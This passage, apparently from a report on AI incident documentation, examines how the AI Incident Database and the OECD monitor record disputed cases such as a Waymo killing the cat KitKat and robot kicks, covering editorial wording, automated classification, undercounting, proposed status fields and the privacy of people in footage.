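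A robot kicked a five-year-old girl at a museum in Xiangyang, China. The museum publicly blamed the robot's operator but did not give the girl's family the operator's training records. Privacy or litigation could explain this, but the museum had made the operator's conduct its main explanation, and good training records would have strengthened its position against the family. Withholding them is modest evidence that they were missing or unhelpful, but it is not evidence about what made the robot kick.

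An investigator should record what they asked for, whom they asked, when they asked, and any answer they received. In the KitKat case, "Waymo did not reply to a request for the car's video" is accurate. "Waymo refused to release the video" implies an answer that Mission Local never received, and "Waymo is hiding the video" adds a motive that nobody has shown.

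## Recording disputed incidents in public databases

An investigator can label each claim about an incident separately, but someone who later looks up the incident in a public database may find only a title and a short paragraph. Whether that entry reflects the dispute depends on who or what wrote it, which sources it draws on, and whether anyone updated it as new evidence came out.

### From viral clip to incident record

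A post or article submitted to the AI Incident Database (AIID) becomes a report, which keeps its own title, author, date and text. An editor then attaches it to an existing incident record or creates a new one. In their editorial guide of October 2026, Atherton and McGregor strictly separate reports from incident records. Editors preserve a report's wording, even if it is sensational, but write the incident record themselves. For example, a New York Times article about KitKat, the San Francisco cat that a Waymo car ran over, has its own page, *Report 6363*, which links to the record of his death. A second article, a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry about the same event becomes another report under the same incident.

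Before creating a record, the editor asks five questions, applied here to a viral robot clip:

1. Is there a specific event? A robot knocking over one person qualifies, but a general complaint about dangerous robots does not.
2. Is an AI system identifiable? The exact model may be unknown, but a source must establish that AI was involved.
3. Is the AI system causally implicated? If a person was moving the robot's arm by remote control, AI may have had no part in the blow.
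4. Is there harm or credible near harm? A bruise can be enough, but a robot that merely looks menacing is not.
5. Is there enough evidence? The editor needs one or more sources for the central facts and must be able to describe any doubts without speculating.

On the first day, editors can often use a clip to answer the first and fourth questions, but not the second and third. If they can't tell whether a submission describes a new qualifying event, they should keep the report and ask for a review.

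The editor also chooses a baseline report, the source that first establishes the record. Atherton and McGregor rank the options.

| Rank | Preferred source |
|---|---|
| 1 | A public document that directly establishes the event, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company disclosure |
| 2 | An independent report with clear sourcing and a stable web address |
| 3 | A specialist or local source with facts unavailable elsewhere |
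| 4 | A first-hand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it |

This order favours sources that readers can find and understand, which are not always the most accurate. Cruise's first crash report to its regulator would rank first, although it left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Atherton and McGregor warn that primary sources can be "self-protective about responsibility" and suggest combining them with journalism. A clip ranks fourth but may still be the best evidence of what physically happened, so it is worth attaching even when a higher-ranked source serves as the baseline.

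The incident date should be the day the harm occurred, with the baseline report's publication date as a last resort. Under this rule, the Reno Cybertruck crash should be dated 6 February 2025, the date police gave, rather than 11 February, the date in the OECD's entry.

### Cautious wording and later corrections

The record's description is usually one paragraph of about 500 characters. Editors use "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" for claims that rest on a source's word. If a company admits an event, editors state the event directly but stay cautious about contested causes. They attribute a court's or regulator's finding to that body, and they still call wrongdoing "alleged" after a settlement without an admission.

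*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the kick in Urumqi under a title that begins "Humanoid Robot Identified as Likely Unitree G1 Reportedly Kicked Boy". This is much better than "Robot goes rogue" because it leaves open who or what started the kick. But "reportedly" applies to the kick, which is visible on video, and readers can't tell from the title that the uncertainty is about who or what controlled the robot.

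AIID originally gave incidents no titles. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains that descriptions tend to change as people learn more, and that companies and non-profits would struggle to agree on titles. Titles make a list of 1,600 incidents far easier to use, but they also give more prominence to an early version of events.

Atherton and McGregor warn that a detection tool's output alone may not be enough to state as fact that AI generated a piece of media. Editors should attribute a contested finding, as in "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated". "May not be enough" is too mild, given how often detectors fail on compressed clips. A mistaken verdict can also become an incident. Atherton's list includes a record of the chatbot Grok reportedly calling a genuine video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake.

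If later reporting undermines a central premise, for example by showing that a forensic report was forged, editors should stop adding material or revise the record to show the uncertainty. If no evidence of AI involvement remains, they may reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

### Recording allegations without ruling on them

AIID records public allegations without deciding whether they are true, so an entry does not establish that an AI system caused harm or that a company did anything wrong.

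This policy makes sense because the editors have no access to logs and no power to question witnesses. If they waited for official findings, they would leave out cases like the kicking of the girl at the Xiangyang museum, which ended in a confidential settlement. Collecting early reports also preserves evidence that might otherwise disappear. A small staff that tried to judge every case would make mistakes, and a wrong verdict would do more damage than an attributed claim.

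"Reportedly" can describe both an anonymous rumour and an event the company has admitted, and people who count records usually treat both alike. An accusation may also seem more credible once it has a number and a page in a database, even if the entry is carefully worded.

The policy makes sense for questions of fault. It is less convincing as a reason not to tell readers which parts of a story have good evidence, because editors already have to judge the evidence when they decide where to put "allegedly".

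### How the OECD monitor classifies news

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) has no editor deciding case by case. According to OECD, its software works through five steps:

1. It takes clusters of news articles tagged with AI topics from Event Registry, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards clusters that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated, using a summary of each cluster.
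3. The models classify each article from its full text. If the articles disagree, the most common label wins, so two "hazard" articles outvote one "incident" article.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles by highly ranked outlets. It does this once, when the entry joins the monitor.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

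AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The four-day window suits a crash that makes the news once, but it works badly for viral incidents because footage, company replies and logs often appear weeks or months later.

Voting is also a poor way to settle a label, because many articles may repeat one source. The articles in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025) show how much the label can depend on how an article describes the case. The model labelled four Chinese-language articles about a man hiding in the boot of a Waymo car "incident", on the grounds that the car had failed to detect him. It labelled Mashable's article about the same case "hazard", on the grounds that a person had caused the situation and nobody had been harmed.

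### KitKat in both databases

KitKat's death has one record in AIID and two main entries in AIM.

| | AIID | AIM, October 2025 | AIM, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | A Waymo "reportedly ran over" the cat | A Waymo "allegedly struck and killed" him | Waymo taxis "caused the deaths of a cat and a dog" |
| Explanation | The cat darted under the car, according to Waymo | The AI system failed to avoid him | The cars failed to detect the animals |
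| Type of harm or harmed party | KitKat, the public of San Francisco and animal life | Psychological | Physical (death) |
| Events covered | One | One | At least three |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1269* had seven reports by August 2026, including the New York Times article about the shop's security footage. Its description was the same as in November 2025, when the page had only one report. It still gave Waymo's account that the cat darted under the car as it was pulling away, although the footage shows the cat under the car for about 25 seconds. Attributing the account to Waymo makes the sentence accurate, but a reader who doesn't open the reports won't learn that the company was wrong. The title also still included "reportedly" months after Waymo had confirmed that its car hit the cat.

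The OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Beloved San Francisco Bodega Cat* describes the event in similarly cautious terms. Its machine-written reasoning counts the death as harm to the community and to the shop's property, which explains why the case is labeled "psychological" although an animal died.

The security footage came out in December, well after the four-day window, and AIM created the OECD entry *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns*. It gives the correct type of harm but states as fact that the car failed to detect the cat. The footage can't show that, and nobody has published the car's data. Two of the entry's six articles are copies of stories from the New York Times and Al Jazeera. A third describes a Waymo on a golf course, which AIM describes in its reasoning as an AI malfunction. If this was the September 2025 drive, Waymo had already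 said a person was at the wheel.

An article attached to the entry about school buses also mentions KitKat's death, so at least three AIM entries include it. The same entry covers a Waymo car's drive into a police standoff in Los Angeles, as do OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicle Drives Into Police Standoff and Faces Community Backlash* (2025) and, apparently, the December entry about the animals. The four entries together cover at least seven different stories, including complaints about noise from a charging station. Counting entries therefore counts some events several times and misses others.

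AIID's editors can also deliberately group several events under one incident number. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1547* (2026) combines 13 occasions on which Waymo cars entered closed motorway construction zones. An editor's note explains the grouping, which lets readers correct the count, but researchers who only count incident numbers will give all 13 events together the same weight as the death of the cat.

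### Media bias, missing detail and undercounting

Duplicates are easier to correct than missing incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to US investors, warns that databases overrepresent large companies from the English-speaking world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined records of 1,331 incidents involving children and found that none contained a child's own account. It also found that harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, are rarely recorded because news reports favour sudden, alarming events.

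*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the AI risks reported in the news varied by country and, in the United States, by the outlet's political leaning.

A few contributors have a large influence on AIID. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, analysed the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024 and found that four named people had submitted about half. At least 15 of the 148 records added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because one editor, Atherton, chose to search its local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. His search also suggests that the database may be missing many incidents from countries where nobody has made a similar search.

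Existing records seldom explain what went wrong. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 AIID incidents with 4,743 reports. Official responses from developers and operators were meant to supply technical details, but only 5.8 per cent of new incidents had received one since AIID began asking for them. Richards, Benn and Zilka conclude that the database is of limited use for learning about technical failures. It is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react, including which incidents get no response.

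It is hard to tell whether more records mean more harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases: public interest in AI produces more reports, while familiar failures stop being news. The paper presents underreporting as probably the larger problem, but does not measure it.

Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among US users or failed to discourage it. They compared database entries with an estimate of how many such conversations took place, and found that the two figures were far apart.

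| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in AIM, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases in AIID | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support over self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The number of matching AIM entries rose almost tenfold, but the number of individual cases rose only from one to three. Meanwhile, the estimated share of conversations with a harmful response fell from 60 to 33 per cent. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. They also measure harmful replies, whereas most database entries concern actual self-harm or lawsuits. Still, it would be badly wrong to conclude from the 77 entries that chatbots had become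 ten times as dangerous.

The OECD's own paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, avoids this mistake by treating the data as media coverage. It sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time.

### A model record for a robot clip

A database could show what is in doubt by giving a separate status to each story's authenticity, place and time, AI involvement, cause, and harm. The example below uses the labels "established", "probable", "disputed" and "unknown" from the previous section.

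In a hypothetical example, a clip shows a humanoid robot greeting visitors in a shopping centre. The robot swings an arm, and a woman beside it falls. A pillar hides the moment the arm may have touched her. The clip appears on 4 March with the caption "Robot attacks shopper". On 9 March, the company that runs the robot replies that an employee was controlling it and that the woman tripped. On 20 July, a safety regulator releases the robot's logs.

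| Field | 4 March: first day | 9 March: company reply | 20 July: logs released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Probable: the uploader supplied the original file | Established: the company confirms the scene | Established |
| Place and time | Place established from shopfronts; time probable from metadata | Established: the company gives the same time | Established |
| AI involvement | Unknown | Probable that an employee moved the arm: company statement, and a photograph of an employee with a controller | Established that greeting software moved the arm: the company's own logs contradict its statement |
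| Cause | Unknown | Disputed: the company says she tripped; her daughter, who stood beside her, says the arm hit her | Probable that the arm knocked her over: the shoulder motor recorded a sudden load just before she fell |
| Harm | Fall probable; injury unknown | Broken wrist probable: a newspaper has seen a hospital letter | Broken wrist established: the company accepts the medical evidence |

The title "Woman Reportedly Fell After Humanoid Robot Swung Its Arm in Shopping Centre" can stay the same throughout because it fits every version. The editor only has to update the statuses and the description. In July, the description might read: "A humanoid robot greeting visitors swung its arm, and a woman beside it fell and broke her wrist. The operating company said an employee was controlling the robot, but its logs show that greeting software moved the arm."

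AI involvement is the most difficult field to fill in. On 4 March the clip might not qualify for AIID, because nobody had established that AI played a part. An editor who had already created a record might remove it on 9 March, when the evidence pointed to remote control, and would then have to restore it in July. It would be better to keep the page and its number, mark AI involvement as doubtful and leave the case out of incident totals for now. Readers who followed an old link would then find the correction instead of a missing page.

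Each status needs a date, a source and a sentence of reasoning. Earlier versions should remain visible so that someone reading the entry in July can see that the company's first account seemed probable in March.

### What status fields would cost and add

Suppose an editor needs 15 minutes to fill in the five fields and 20 minutes for each of two later checks, a total of 55 minutes per record. These times are guesses. At that rate, the 148 records AIID added between May and July 2026 would take about 136 hours. Limiting the work to the 18 records about robots, vehicles and other physical systems would reduce this to 16.5 hours. Filling in the fields for the 1,460 incidents AIID held in mid-2026 would take another 365 hours, even without later checks.

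A sensible start would be to use the fields only when the evidence is footage or a screenshot, or when the parties contradict each other. Other records could be marked "not assessed", which, unlike "unknown", means that nobody has looked.

Consistency would be harder to achieve. One editor may call a claim "probable" when another calls it "disputed", so two people should occasionally label the same sample independently. They could measure their agreement with kappa, the statistic used in the study of scheming reports, but unweighted, because the four labels don't form a simple scale. Labels can also go out of date, as the KitKat description did. Showing the date of the last check would at least warn readers. The fields would also bring AIID closer to judging cases, and companies might object more strongly to "established" than to "reportedly".

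Researchers could count only the incidents in which AI involvement is established, then check whether their result changes when they add the probable ones. They could also measure how often a company's first account turns out to be wrong and how long corrections take. If a large share of records had an unknown cause, researchers could see where the missing logs matter most. They would still miss incidents that nobody reported, and they would need figures on how much people use each system to calculate an incident rate.

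### The privacy of people in the footage

A person who falls over in front of a robot hasn't chosen to be in a permanent public record. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to describe harmed people by group first, such as "elderly scam victims", and to name them only if doing so materially improves the record. Naming is easier to justify for someone who brings a public lawsuit or campaigns publicly. The KitKat record follows this approach, naming the cat but referring to the people only as "local residents" and "a bartender".

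Naming of victims has been inconsistent. One title in Atherton's roundup calls the victim of a deepfake scam only a "woman" from a town in Ontario, while another gives a scam victim's full name. The second person may have wanted publicity, but the title doesn't show that.

Leaving a name out of the record gives limited protection, because AIID also keeps the full text of the attached reports. If one of them names the woman in the shopping centre, a web search for her name may still lead to the incident. Her age, the date and the name of the centre could also identify her. Editors can reduce the risk by omitting details that don't affect the analysis and by choosing a picture of the robot instead of a frame showing her face. They need only record that a newspaper saw the hospital letter.

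The same care should extend to the uploader, the employee with the controller and anyone in the background, especially children. Investigators may need the unblurred original to check who stood where, but they can store it privately and publish a blurred copy. If the woman later asks the database's editors to remove her name or image, they can usually do so without losing anything researchers need.
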